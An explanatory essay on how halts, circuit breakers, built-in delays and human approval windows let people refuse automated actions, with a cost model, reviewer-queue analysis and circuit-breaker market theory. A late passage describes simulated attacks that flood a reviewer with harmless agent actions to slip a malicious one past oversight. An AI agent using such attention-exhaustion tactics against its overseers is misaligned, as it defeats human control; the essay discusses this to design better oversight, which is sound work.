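# When Automated Systems Act Too Fast for People to Refuse: Trading Halts, Circuit Breakers and Deliberate Delays

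## What a person needs in order to refuse an automated action

Automated systems trade shares, disconnect faulty power lines and install software updates. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, send messages and run commands. In most of these settings a person or body, such as a risk manager, grid operator, system administrator or user, has the right to stop an action. That right is of little use if the action finishes before they can object. Exchanges, engineers and regulators have tried to protect the right with halts, circuit breakers and built-in delays. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about this problem since at least the 1970s.

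In a hypothetical payment office, a bank's software prepares outgoing transfers and shows them to a clerk one at a time. Each transfer stays on her screen for ten seconds, with the payee, the amount and a "stop" button. Unless she presses it in that time, the money leaves and the bank cannot get it back. Over an eight-hour day of back-to-back transfers, she sees 2,880.

The clerk is the approver, meaning the person or body entitled to refuse an automated action. Her refusal window runs from when she can first know of a transfer until she can no longer stop it, which here is ten seconds at most. Her response time is how long she needs to notice the transfer, understand it, decide and press the button.

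### Four conditions of a working refusal

The stop button works only if the clerk is notified of the transfer and has enough time and the power to stop it, and if people can tolerate the result of stopping it. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

A clerk may have ten seconds to act, a button that stops the payment, and no harm to fear from stopping it, but if the screen shows only a reference number, she cannot tell a fraud from somebody's rent. Notice also fails when the approver is looking elsewhere. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a television show played on the safety driver's phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's design, which did too little to make sure she was watching. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal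 data, includes the case in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

Earlier warning is not always better. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes airliners that delay the fire bell when an engine catches fire during take-off, for example until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since the take-off decision speed. Beyond that speed the crew has to continue the take-off, so an earlier bell would distract them with a choice they no longer have.

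A person needs enough time to refuse an automated action, and the other conditions for refusal depend on this one. If *W* is the refusal window and *R* is the clerk's response time, she can refuse a transfer only if *R* ≤ *W*. *R* varies from one transfer to the next, so the bank has only a probability that *R* ≤ *W*, and an average across all transfers can be very misleading. Suppose the window is ten seconds, and the clerk needs four seconds for a familiar payee and forty for an unfamiliar one. She is in time for almost every transfer but too late for almost every transfer worth stopping. If she does spend forty seconds on an unfamiliar payee, that transfer goes through after ten, and three more go through unread while she thinks. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) describes a grimmer case, in which an operator takes a man firing a rifle for a hostile target,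 when a few more seconds to look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

The window can also be shorter than it looks. If the software released the money after two seconds but left the details on the screen for another eight, the clerk would have only two seconds to refuse. The EDPS describes a similar problem with systems that pick out people for arrest and search. A human reviewer may later release a wrongly identified suspect, but the review starts too late to prevent the arrest.

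People may also lack the power to refuse. The stop button might require a supervisor's password, or the supervisor might discourage clerks from pressing it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Heavy workloads and limited training made things worse, so lack of power was not the only problem. A clearer case is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used to standardise British school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group could see what was happening but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control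 to act on it. The researchers worry about people being made responsible for preventing harm without being given the means, because from outside this looks like control.

The last thing to consider is what happens after a person stops the action. If the transfer on the clerk's screen is a company's payroll, due by noon, wrongly stopping it may do more damage than most mistaken payments. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which people can leave a system stopped without serious harm. A car is in a safe state when it is parked, but not when it has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway.

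A refusal is also easier to make when it stops only the action in question. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes intervention from emergency shutdown. A driver who sees a group of preschoolers coming can pause an automatic parking manoeuvre, wait for them to pass and let it resume. When a system makes separate decisions, the equivalent is to reject one and leave the system running. If the clerk's only control switched off every payment in the bank, refusing one suspicious transfer would hold up hundreds of others, and hesitating over that would use up some of her ten seconds.

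The EDPS briefing uses a different list of conditions, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024): means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions" (a commitment to reducing the risks). This list omits time and the result of stopping, although the EDPS separately tells organisations to give reviewers sufficient time. Intentions are not among the four conditions above because they affect whether a person would refuse well, while the conditions concern whether she could refuse at all. The two can be hard to separate. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme of 2016 to 2019, staff had a formal duty to check debt notices, but many passed them through unexamined under targets that rewarded volume. The briefing treats this as a problem of intentions, but it looks at least as much like a shortage of time, since a daily target limits the minutes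 available for each notice.

### Silence as yes, silence as no

The payment office uses an exception rule, under which an action goes ahead unless a person objects in time. The bank could switch to a consent rule, under which an action waits until a person approves it. It would need to rewrite the software so that a transfer leaves only when the clerk presses "send". Human-factors engineers call these rules management by exception and management by consent.

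The two rules differ when nobody answers. Suppose the clerk is away or busy for a tenth of the day, and ten of the 2,880 transfers are fraudulent. Under the exception rule, 288 transfers go out unread, and on average one of them is fraudulent. Under the consent rule, no fraudulent transfer goes out unread, but about 287 honest payments wait for her to return. Which outcome is worse depends on what a stolen payment costs compared with a late one, which the next section works out. The consent rule also needs a safe state far more often, because transfers stop whenever the clerk is unavailable.

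Sharkey sets out five levels of human control over weapons, from a person deliberating about the target before starting any attack, which he regards as the ideal, to a program that selects and attacks targets by itself. At the third level, the program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the person has a limited time to veto it. If the operator is distracted for that whole time, the attack goes ahead at the fourth level but not at the third.

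A consent rule lets a clerk take as long as she likes over each transfer, but the queue grows while she decides. If transfers arrive every ten seconds, she can keep up only by spending ten seconds or less on each, on average. Under that pressure people approve by habit. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS briefing calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019). When approval becomes a habit, a consent rule works much like an exception rule, except that someone still has to click to approve.

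For some actions, asking first is a mistake. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a ground-proximity alarm by applying maximum thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by retracting it for them, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together. A prompt asking for approval would have taken time the crew did not have.

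### The ten-level scale

Both rules have a place on a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Sheridan published a simplified version in 1992, which Inagaki reprints. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
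3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person "a restricted time to veto" and then acts.
7. The computer acts and must then inform the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person on request.
9. The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer acts alone and ignores the person.

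The consent rule is level 5 and the exception rule is level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person has no chance to refuse before the system acts, although they may still be able to undo some of the damage. The payment office is at level 6, but if the money left as soon as the transfer appeared on the screen, it would be at level 7 with the same display.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the ten levels but changed what they apply to. They divided the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The published table of ten levels covers decision and action selection, as its heading in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* shows.

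In a payment office, software collects account data, computes a fraud score, picks the transfers to release and sends them. A clerk can veto transfers between the last two steps, but she bases her decision on information from the first two. A wrongly low fraud score can keep her from stopping a fraudulent transfer as surely as a broken veto button.

The scale does not account for how much time a person has to refuse. Level 6 covers both a veto period of half a second and one of two days. Inagaki classes the traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners, which calls out "climb, climb, climb" when another aircraft comes too close, as only level 4, because it suggests a manoeuvre but has no mechanical means of carrying it out. Pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, but they are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. That leaves them less time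 to think than a level 6 system with an hour's delay would.

Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the whole scale. It calls the single dimension "mind-limiting" because a line from human control to computer control suggests that more of one means less of the other, when a good design might have plenty of both. It also quotes Sheridan's own remark, from 2000, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The objection is fair when the scale is used to guide design, but levels 5 and 6 still work well for describing who has to act and what silence means.

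### Devices that lengthen the window

Where the refusal window is too short, designers can hold the action back. Six devices for doing so recur in markets and software.

| Device | What it is | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A stop in trading of one security or a whole market, for seconds, minutes or the rest of the day | All trades in that security or market, sound ones included |
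| Circuit breaker | A rule that triggers a halt automatically when prices or some other measure reach a set limit | The same trades as a halt, without waiting for a person to order it |
| Speed bump | A small fixed or random delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders | Nothing; orders arrive slightly later |
| Timelock | A delay written into software between the announcement of a change and its taking effect | Nothing by itself; the change waits |
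| Staged rollout | The release of a change to a few machines first, and to the rest only after a waiting period | The spread of a faulty change, if someone spots the fault during the wait |
| Kill switch | A control that cancels an automated system's pending actions and blocks new ones | Everything that the system has not yet completed |

Halts, circuit breakers and kill switches take effect only when there are signs of trouble. In the payment office, a manager who suspends all transfers for fifteen minutes is using a halt, and software that suspends them once the hourly total passes €2 million is a circuit breaker. These devices cause little disruption on a normal day, but some harm has usually happened by the time they operate, and a kill switch cannot recover money that has already been sent.

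The other three delay good and bad actions alike. With a timelock, the bank might announce each change to its list of trusted payees two days before the change takes effect. This helps only if somebody reads the announcement and somebody has the power to cancel the change. With a staged rollout, a new version of the payment program might run at one branch for a day before the others receive it. The other branches then have a day to refuse it, but the first branch has no such delay.

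Unlike a trading halt, a speed bump usually lasts a small fraction of a second, which is too short for any person to use. It gives computers time to withdraw an outdated price before a faster trader can act on it, and they do so on instructions that somebody wrote long before.

### From microseconds to days

How much delay a person would need depends on how fast the system acts. The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* places industrial process control among the slower systems, since minutes or hours may pass before a control action has most of its effect. Software governance, in which the users of a shared program (often one running on a blockchain) vote on changes to it, is slower still. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

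| Time available | What happens in that time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 microseconds | An exchange's computer matches a buy order with a sell order | Nothing |
| 10 to 100 milliseconds | Protective equipment on a power line detects a fault and disconnects the line | Nothing |
| 100 to 500 milliseconds | A driver checks and corrects the steering once, by Herrmann's figure | Adjust a task already in hand |
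| **1 to 10 seconds** | A pilot starts to climb after a collision warning; the clerk's transfer leaves | **Give a trained response to a familiar signal** |
| **10 seconds to several minutes** | A short trading halt begins and ends | **Read an unfamiliar case, understand it and decide** |
| Minutes to hours | A process plant responds to a control action | Consult colleagues and check records |
| Days | A timelock on a software change runs out | Organise an objection by a group |

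The times in the table span about ten orders of magnitude. Human response times, in the two bold rows, span fewer than three of these, and later experiments measured them. The driver's half-second falls outside those rows because the driver is already watching the road with both hands on the wheel, while an approver must first notice that there is something to refuse.

An approver who is too slow to refuse a single action may still be able to stop a stream of them. Suppose a faulty version of the bank's program sends a €50 transfer every millisecond. The clerk cannot stop the first transfer. If she presses a kill switch after thirty seconds, 30,000 transfers worth €1.5 million will have gone. The loss is the rate of actions times the loss per action times the response time, so halving the program's rate reduces the loss as much as halving the clerk's response time. Herrmann makes a related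 case for occasional intervention, arguing that people surrounded by many automated processes have neither the capacity nor the time to control each one continuously. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks to change the system and prevent future harm.

The bank's remaining option is to refuse beforehand, through limits set in advance. A person chooses these limits, and the machine may act within them without asking. With a ceiling of €100,000 an hour, the faulty program would reach its limit after 2,000 transfers, two seconds after the fault began, whether or not the clerk was at her desk.

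## Theory: how long a refusal window should be

If the bank gave the clerk a minute for each transfer instead of ten seconds, she would stop more of the fraudulent ones, but every honest payment would leave fifty seconds later. A small model shows when the longer delay is worthwhile. The model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

### One action, one window

Suppose the bank holds an action for *d* seconds and then lets it go through unless somebody objects. Waiting costs *c* euros a second. The action is harmful with probability *p*, and a harmful action that goes through does damage *H*. Nobody can object in the first *t*₀ seconds, because the approver has to notice and read the action first. After that, the time until somebody objects to a harmful action is exponentially distributed with mean *T*, so the chance that no objection has come yet falls to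 37% of its value every *T* seconds.

The expected loss is:

- *c*·*d* + *p*·*H*, if *d* is shorter than *t*₀
- *c*·*d* + *p*·*H*·exp(−(*d* − *t*₀)/*T*), if *d* is at least *t*₀

Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful and does €100,000 of damage, so *p*·*H* is €1,000. Let *t*₀ be 5 seconds and *T* be 20 seconds.

| Cost of waiting | Best window | Harmful actions that still go through | Expected loss | Loss with a ten-second window |
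|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 a second | 83 seconds | 2% | €103 | €789 |
| €10 a second | 37 seconds | 20% | €572 | €879 |
| €30 a second | None | 100% | €1,000 | €1,079 |

Lengthening the window by a second is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than *c* euros of expected damage. This holds until the window reaches *d* = *t*₀ + *T*·ln(*p*·*H*/(*c*·*T*)), which is 5 + 20·ln 50, or about 83 seconds, when waiting costs €1 a second. At €30 a second the formula gives about 15 seconds, but a window of that length costs €457 in waiting and still allows €600 of expected damage. The total of €1,057 is more than the €1,000 cost of having no window. If waiting is expensive enough, having no window costs less than having one of any length.

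A window shorter than *t*₀ only adds to the loss, because nobody can use it. At €1 a second, a three-second window raises the loss from €1,000 to €1,003. Windows only slightly longer than *t*₀ are nearly as bad. As waiting gets more expensive, the best window shrinks to a minimum of about 18 seconds, at roughly €27 a second. Above that price, it is best to have no window at all. The 18-second minimum depends only on *t*₀ and *T*, so a ten-second window is never the best choice for an approver with these response times, whatever the sums at stake.

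The best window lengthens only slowly as the harm grows. At €1 a second, ten times the damage lengthens it from 83 seconds to 129. Speeding up the approver does more. If a clearer screen halved *T* to ten seconds, the best window would fall to 51 seconds and the loss from €103 to €61.

Published models use the same ingredients on other timescales. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines how long a developer should hold back an AI model that anyone will be able to download. It assumes that each year of delay adds a constant loss, and that the chance that selected defenders have finished preparing rises exponentially with the length of the window. It has no equivalent of *t*₀, so even a very short delay helps a little.

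*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check drafts written by AI. The chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time towards a floor, since reviewers may miss some errors however long they look. Adding a 10% floor to the window model shortens the best window by only two seconds, to 81 seconds, but almost doubles the loss, to €201, because more time does not help with harm the approver cannot recognise.

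### What the waiting buys

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of waiting for environmental decisions that nobody can reverse. The standard example is a landowner who can develop her land now or leave it alone for another period. She cannot undo the development, and she will know more about its value later. If she waits, she can pick the better use once she knows which it is. The value of waiting is the average result of choosing with that knowledge minus the average result of the best choice without it. It cannot be negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

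Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived a similar quantity in 1994 for a firm deciding when to build a factory, and called it the value of the option to postpone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two models are formally equivalent. He adds that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A window shorter than *t*₀ therefore fails, because it adds delay but no learning.

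The same arithmetic applies to the clerk. Suppose an honest transfer is worth €2,000 to the customer. Sending every transfer unread yields an average of €980 each (0.99 × €2,000, minus the €1,000 of expected damage), and refusing them all yields nothing. Someone who could tell honest transfers from fraudulent ones would average €1,980. The €1,000 difference equals *p*·*H* and is the most that any window on this transfer can be worth. An 83-second window secures 98% of it, less the cost of waiting. In the simplest version of the theory, the landowner learns the truth when the second period begins, but the clerk learns it only if she reads the screen.

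*Metis AI* (2026) applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to AI systems. It argues that a system built to maximise expected utility commits to irreversible actions too early because it does not properly account for the options they rule out. That is true of a system that compares only "act" with "don't act", but it does not make maximising the wrong approach. Arrow and Fisher's landowner also maximises an expected value, but her choices include "wait and see", and a designer can give the machine that choice too.

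### When nobody answers

The analysis so far assumes an exception rule. Under a consent rule, if approvals arrive as quickly as objections do, the average wait is *t*₀ + *T*, or 25 seconds, and the loss is €25, €250 and €750 at the three prices in the table. The consent rule is cheaper at all three prices because approval ends the wait, whereas under the exception rule every honest transfer must wait for the whole window. Adding a "release now" button to the exception rule would recover much of the difference.

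Those figures hold only if the person always answers. When the person doesn't answer, the exception rule loses *p*·*H* on average, and the consent rule loses the value of the honest actions it blocks. In the example above, if blocked payments never go out, an unanswered transfer costs an average of €1,000 under the exception rule and €1,980 under the consent rule. If honest transfers were worth €500 instead of €2,000, the consent rule would lose only €495 and would be the better default.

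The payment office has 287 honest transfers for each fraudulent one, and under a consent rule an honest transfer that goes unanswered is only delayed. If each delay costs €20, the consent rule is better as long as the average fraud costs more than 287 × €20, or €5,740. This threshold doesn't depend on how much of the day the clerk is away, because the same transfers go unanswered under either rule.

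The comparison is an instance of a general method that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which chooses between a person and a machine by expected value. A designer needs the chances of misses and false alarms for each, the probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that the method can also compare modes of automation, and the consent and exception rules are two such modes.

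Both rules also assume that the bank can leave an action pending and lose no more than *c* a second. Without a safe state, the wait itself does damage. For example, software might be about to open a relief valve in a chemical plant, where delaying the action by more than ten seconds adds €2,000 of damage. At €1 a second, the 83-second window would cost €2,103, which is worse than having no window. The best window is exactly ten seconds, with a loss of €789, although it catches only 22% of harmful actions. If the damage began after four seconds, it would be best to have no window. A consent rule suits this plant badly, since in nearly four cases out of five no answer would come within ten seconds. Power grids are a real system of this kind.

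The OECD points out in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible, so delay is not automatically the cautious option. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the EU's AI Act as meaning that makers of high-risk agents should document the consequences of not performing an action, including how urgent it is, as well as the consequences of performing it. Without that information nobody can estimate *c*, or find out that it jumps after ten seconds.

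### More cases than one person can read

A clerk who needs 45 seconds for each case can read 80 in an hour. If 120 arrive each hour, the backlog under a consent rule grows by 40 cases an hour. After one hour, a new case waits half an hour to be read. After an eight-hour day, the queue holds 320 cases, or four hours' work.

Under the exception rule the backlog does not grow, because unread cases go out automatically. With an 83-second window, at least 40 of the 120 cases go out each hour before she has finished with them, and the number can easily be higher. Suppose that a case arrives every 30 seconds and she always takes the oldest one still open. She finishes the first three in time, but soon she is opening each case with 30 seconds left when she needs 45, so she works without a break and stops nothing. If she always took the newest case instead, she would finish two cases in three.

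Cases can wait a long time even when the reviewer is not fully busy, because they arrive unevenly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue, the average wait before anybody opens a case is the product of the typical reading time, a term for how much reading times vary, and the ratio of busy time to idle time. If the clerk takes 45 seconds on every case and cases arrive at random, the average wait is about 23 seconds at 40 cases an hour. At 72 an hour, when she is still idle for six minutes of every hour, it is more than three minutes. The formula assumes that each case stays in the queue until somebody reads it, as under a consent rule. An 83-second refusal window would close well before that three-minute wait was over.

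Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a sensible reviewer responds to congestion by checking less. Each minute she spends on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so she lets more of the moderately risky ones through unread and spends less time on those she opens.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how this affects safety. A guard program scored 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge, and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. When the guard sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The result follows almost directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulation involved no human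 reviewers. But it shows that asking a person more often can make things worse even if every question is reasonable on its own.

The obvious remedies are to add reviewers or reduce the number of cases. Two clerks could read 160 cases an hour, enough for the 120 that arrive. Lengthening the window would not help, because a third of the cases would still go unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding latency, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more people. Adding latency helps only if it slows the arrival of new cases.

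*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that have to review AI output, caps how much enters the queue directly and attaches a cost to every submission beyond the cap. Overload then raises a visible question of who gets reviewed, instead of quietly lowering the quality of review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) has a prediction program refer a case to a person when it cannot settle on one answer. If referrals exceed what the reviewers can handle, the program allows more errors of its own so that it refers fewer cases and the reviewers can read the ones they receive.

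### Holding fewer actions, and holding them more cheaply

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts the delays before an agent's action into four kinds: none, a fixed time, a time calculated from some measure, and a wait until another party acknowledges the action. A designer could use the window formula to set a calculated delay. If delay costs €1 a second, with *t*₀ and *T* as before, a window is worthwhile only for actions whose expected harm is above about €38. If people can reverse an action, *H* is only the cost of undoing it, which is below €38 for most such actions.

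Irreversible actions seem to be rare on average in AI agents' work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls, the single steps in which an agent runs code or uses another program. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the clerk's 80 readings an hour would cover 10,000 actions. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and software engineering accounted for almost half the sample. The study also examined each call in isolation, so it could not show whether a series of harmless steps added up to something irreversible. For an agent that only makes payments, the share would be close to 100%.

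A refusal window also depends on sorting actions correctly, because a dangerous action that is wrongly let through gets no window at all. On Turan's difficult cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging practically all the safe ones too. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. Irreversibility is probably easier to judge than risk, because whether a sent email can be recalled doesn't depend on the reviewer's attitude to risk, but Turan did not test this.

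*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) has the developer, rather than the agent, decide in advance where human review is mandatory, where an agent may ask for it and where it isn't needed. A separate program enforces these rules. It can allow an action, block it, pass it to a person, or let it through with changes, such as a reduced amount. Changing the action adds no waiting time. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times on each of three test applications, with a script approving every request. The runs showed that the software can pause an agent, but didn't test how well people would use the pause.

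A designer can also make each second of waiting cheaper. Nannini and colleagues propose tracing which of an agent's planned steps depend on the held action and suspending only those. An agent preparing a conference might keep comparing caterers and drafting the programme while it waits for approval to pay the venue's deposit. If stopping the whole job costs €10 a second and stopping only the dependent steps costs €1, the loss in the window model drops from €572 to €103, and the best window grows from 37 seconds to 83.

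The saving is smaller if the person says no, because some of the work done in the meantime may be useless. Dependencies can also be hard to see. For example, two emails to the same supplier may share no data and still contradict each other. Nannini and colleagues want the system to reassess the dependent steps against current conditions once the answer arrives, since the original plan may no longer make sense.

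### Where the model misleads

The exponential curve assumes that an approver who has been silent for one minute is as likely to object in the next second as one who has been silent for ten minutes. In practice, the approver who has been silent for ten minutes has probably left the room, or has read the transfer and found nothing wrong with it. The true curve would then flatten out, and the last part of a long window would add fewer objections than the formula predicts. Experiments on real reviewers would be needed to determine the curve's shape.

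The model also treats each case separately. With the 83-second window, 2% of harmful actions get through. If ten fraudulent transfers arrived and the clerk's chance of missing each were independent of the others, she would miss all ten about once in 10^17 tries. But if the ten are so alike that she either catches them all or misses them all, she misses all ten once in fifty. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so the formula does not reflect the greater risk of missing all ten. This matters most for faulty software, which repeats one mistake many times.

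People who want a harmful action to succeed will study the window. A thief can send the transfer at three in the morning, or imitate a familiar payee so that the clerk takes longer to become suspicious. Both raise *T* for the transfers the window is meant to stop. If the bank holds only payments with an expected harm above €38, then at a fraud rate of one in a hundred it holds those above roughly €3,800. The thief can avoid a hold by taking the €100,000 in 27 smaller payments. A preset limit on the total sent to any new payee would deal with this better than a longer window.

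Attackers can also use up the reviewer's attention. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that passed 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that passed on 26% began to fail only after about 100.

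## Theory: what trading halts and speed races do to markets

Traders adapt to a halt they can anticipate. If a circuit breaker stops all trading once the market has fallen 7%, investors behave differently when it is down 5% or 6%. Economists disagree about circuit breakers partly because some model what people learn during a halt and others model what people do before it.

### Why a pause might help

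On Black Monday in October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell more than 20%, and the following year US markets introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. Greenwald and Stein (1991) make the classic argument for one in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, using models in which crashes result from the limitations of the orders that traders can place.

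An investor can send a market order, which buys at whatever price is on offer when it arrives, or a limit order, which buys only at a stated price or better. Suppose heavy selling has pushed a share she values at €100 down to €90. She would like 1,000 shares at €90, but only 100 at €99. If she sends a market order for 1,000 and many other buyers do the same, she may pay €99 for all of them. If she sends a limit order at €90, she may get nothing, or she may get her shares only because the price is on its way to €80 for a reason she hasn't heard. So she buys less than she would if she knew the final price, or doesn't buy at all. When other buyers do the same, the price falls further than the selling alone would justify.

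A halt gives these buyers time. The exchange can collect orders while trading is stopped and publish the price at which they would match, and buyers can revise their orders before any trade takes place. Greenwald and Stein claim only that properly designed circuit breakers may help a market absorb large volumes of selling.

The argument is weaker when the price is falling because of bad news. If a company has just lost its main customer, its shares are worth less, and a halt only delays the fall in price. Draus and Van Achter (2012), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, add that nobody knows the new price while the market is closed, and this uncertainty may cause panic when trading resumes. As with Arrow and Fisher's landowner, waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime.

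*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) summarises a different kind of pause, which Ananth Madhavan proposed in 1992. Trades carry information, so stopping them altogether can make it harder for people to work out what a share is worth. Madhavan suggested that the exchange instead switch to a call auction, in which it gathers orders for a while and then matches them all at one price.

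### Why a pause might do harm

In a model published in 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that investors who need to trade may do so earlier if they fear a halt will stop them later. Suppose a pension fund has to sell a large holding today. It plans to sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon, and each sale would push the price down by 2% for an hour or so. If a 3% fall would close the market for the day, the fund might not get to make its second sale. It therefore sells everything in the morning, which pushes the price down by 4% and causes a halt.

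In the magnet effect, prices move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. Subrahmanyam's model assumes that investors have fixed amounts to trade. Chen, Petukhov and Wang derived the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017 draft of an article published in 2024), using a model in which investors choose how much to hold at every moment and there is no hidden information or panic.

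The model follows two investors, here called Anna and Ben, through a single trading day. Anna correctly forecasts what shares will be worth at the end of the day, while Ben's forecast is too low by 2% over a full day. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither changes their mind. In the draft's main example, Anna starts with 90% of all the wealth, and the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls 5% from the open.

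A simplified version with round numbers shows the mechanism. Say Anna values a share at €100 and Ben values it at €98.

**While the market is open**, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth, or about €99.80. Anna thinks shares are cheap at that price, so she borrows money from Ben to buy more than she could otherwise afford. Ben sells shares short, which means he sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less.

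**When the market closes**, neither of them can trade until the end of the day. If bad news arrives, Anna can't sell, and because she bought shares with borrowed money, she could lose everything. Ben faces the same danger if good news arrives. The investors in the model won't accept any risk of losing everything, so Anna sells the shares she bought with borrowed money and Ben closes his short sales. Ben now has to put all his money into shares, which he will do only at his own valuation. The price therefore drops to €98, even without any news.

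**Before the market closes**, Anna can see this coming. As the threshold gets nearer, she sells some of the shares she bought with borrowed money, which moves the price towards Ben's valuation. Chen and colleagues describe this as a kind of "self-predatory" trading.

With an opening price of €99.80, the threshold is €94.81. Without a circuit breaker, it would take bad news worth about 5% to push the price that low, but with one it takes only about 3.3%, which is enough to lower Ben's valuation from €98 to €94.81. If news moves the value of shares by about 3% on a typical day, the circuit breaker raises the chance of reaching the threshold from roughly 9% to 27%. This overstates the effect because it keeps Ben's valuation 2% below Anna's all day, while in the full model the gap shrinks as the end of the day approaches.

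The draft's own figures show the same pattern. Without a circuit breaker, the volatility of share prices peaks at about 3.2% a day. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold if the halt comes a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if it comes three quarters of the way through. The earlier halt has a larger effect because it keeps investors out of the market for longer. The effect on prices is smaller than the effect on volatility, at most 1.2% for the earlier halt and 0.3% for the later one.

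A halt lowers the price more when the pessimist is poorer. If Anna and Ben each had half the wealth, the normal price would be €98.99 and a halt would lower it by 1%, compared with 1.8% when Ben has a tenth. A pessimist with little money hardly affects the price until the halt, when he determines it.

In the draft, the circuit breaker makes days with a gap of more than 6.5% between the high and low price less common, but days with a gap of 4.5% to 6.5% more common, so whether it looks successful depends on the measure used. An upper limit on a rising market also lowers the price, but it reduces volatility instead of increasing it.

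### How much of this depends on the assumptions

The result relies heavily on Anna's refusal to carry any debt through a halt, because in the main model the price could fall by any amount while the market is closed. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which prices move in 500 small steps and shares can lose at most about half their value in a day. In that version, Anna can keep some of the shares she bought with borrowed money through a halt.

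When the optimist has 30% or 60% of the wealth, the circuit breaker still lowers prices and increases volatility. When she has 90%, as in the main example, it raises prices and reduces volatility. The model therefore predicts a magnet effect only in markets where optimists don't hold nearly all the wealth, or where they are very afraid of debt during a halt.

In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. The US circuit breaker does this only after a fall of 20%, while falls of 7% and 13% stop trading for 15 minutes. Investors have much less reason to sell borrowed shares before a 15-minute halt, although they may worry that a second halt will follow.

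The model also leaves out the problems that Greenwald and Stein thought a halt could solve. Chen and colleagues left them out to see what harm a halt does in a market that works well, so the model can't show whether a halt would do more good than harm in one that works badly.

Even so, a halt can sometimes make investors better off. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the effect depends on why people trade. If Anna and Ben trade to share risk, closing the market prevents trades that help both. If they trade because Ben is wrong, closing it keeps him from losing more money on his mistake. That protection was small in the 2017 draft, where Anna finished the day with an average of 90.36% of the wealth with a circuit breaker and 90.43% without one.

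### Choosing the threshold

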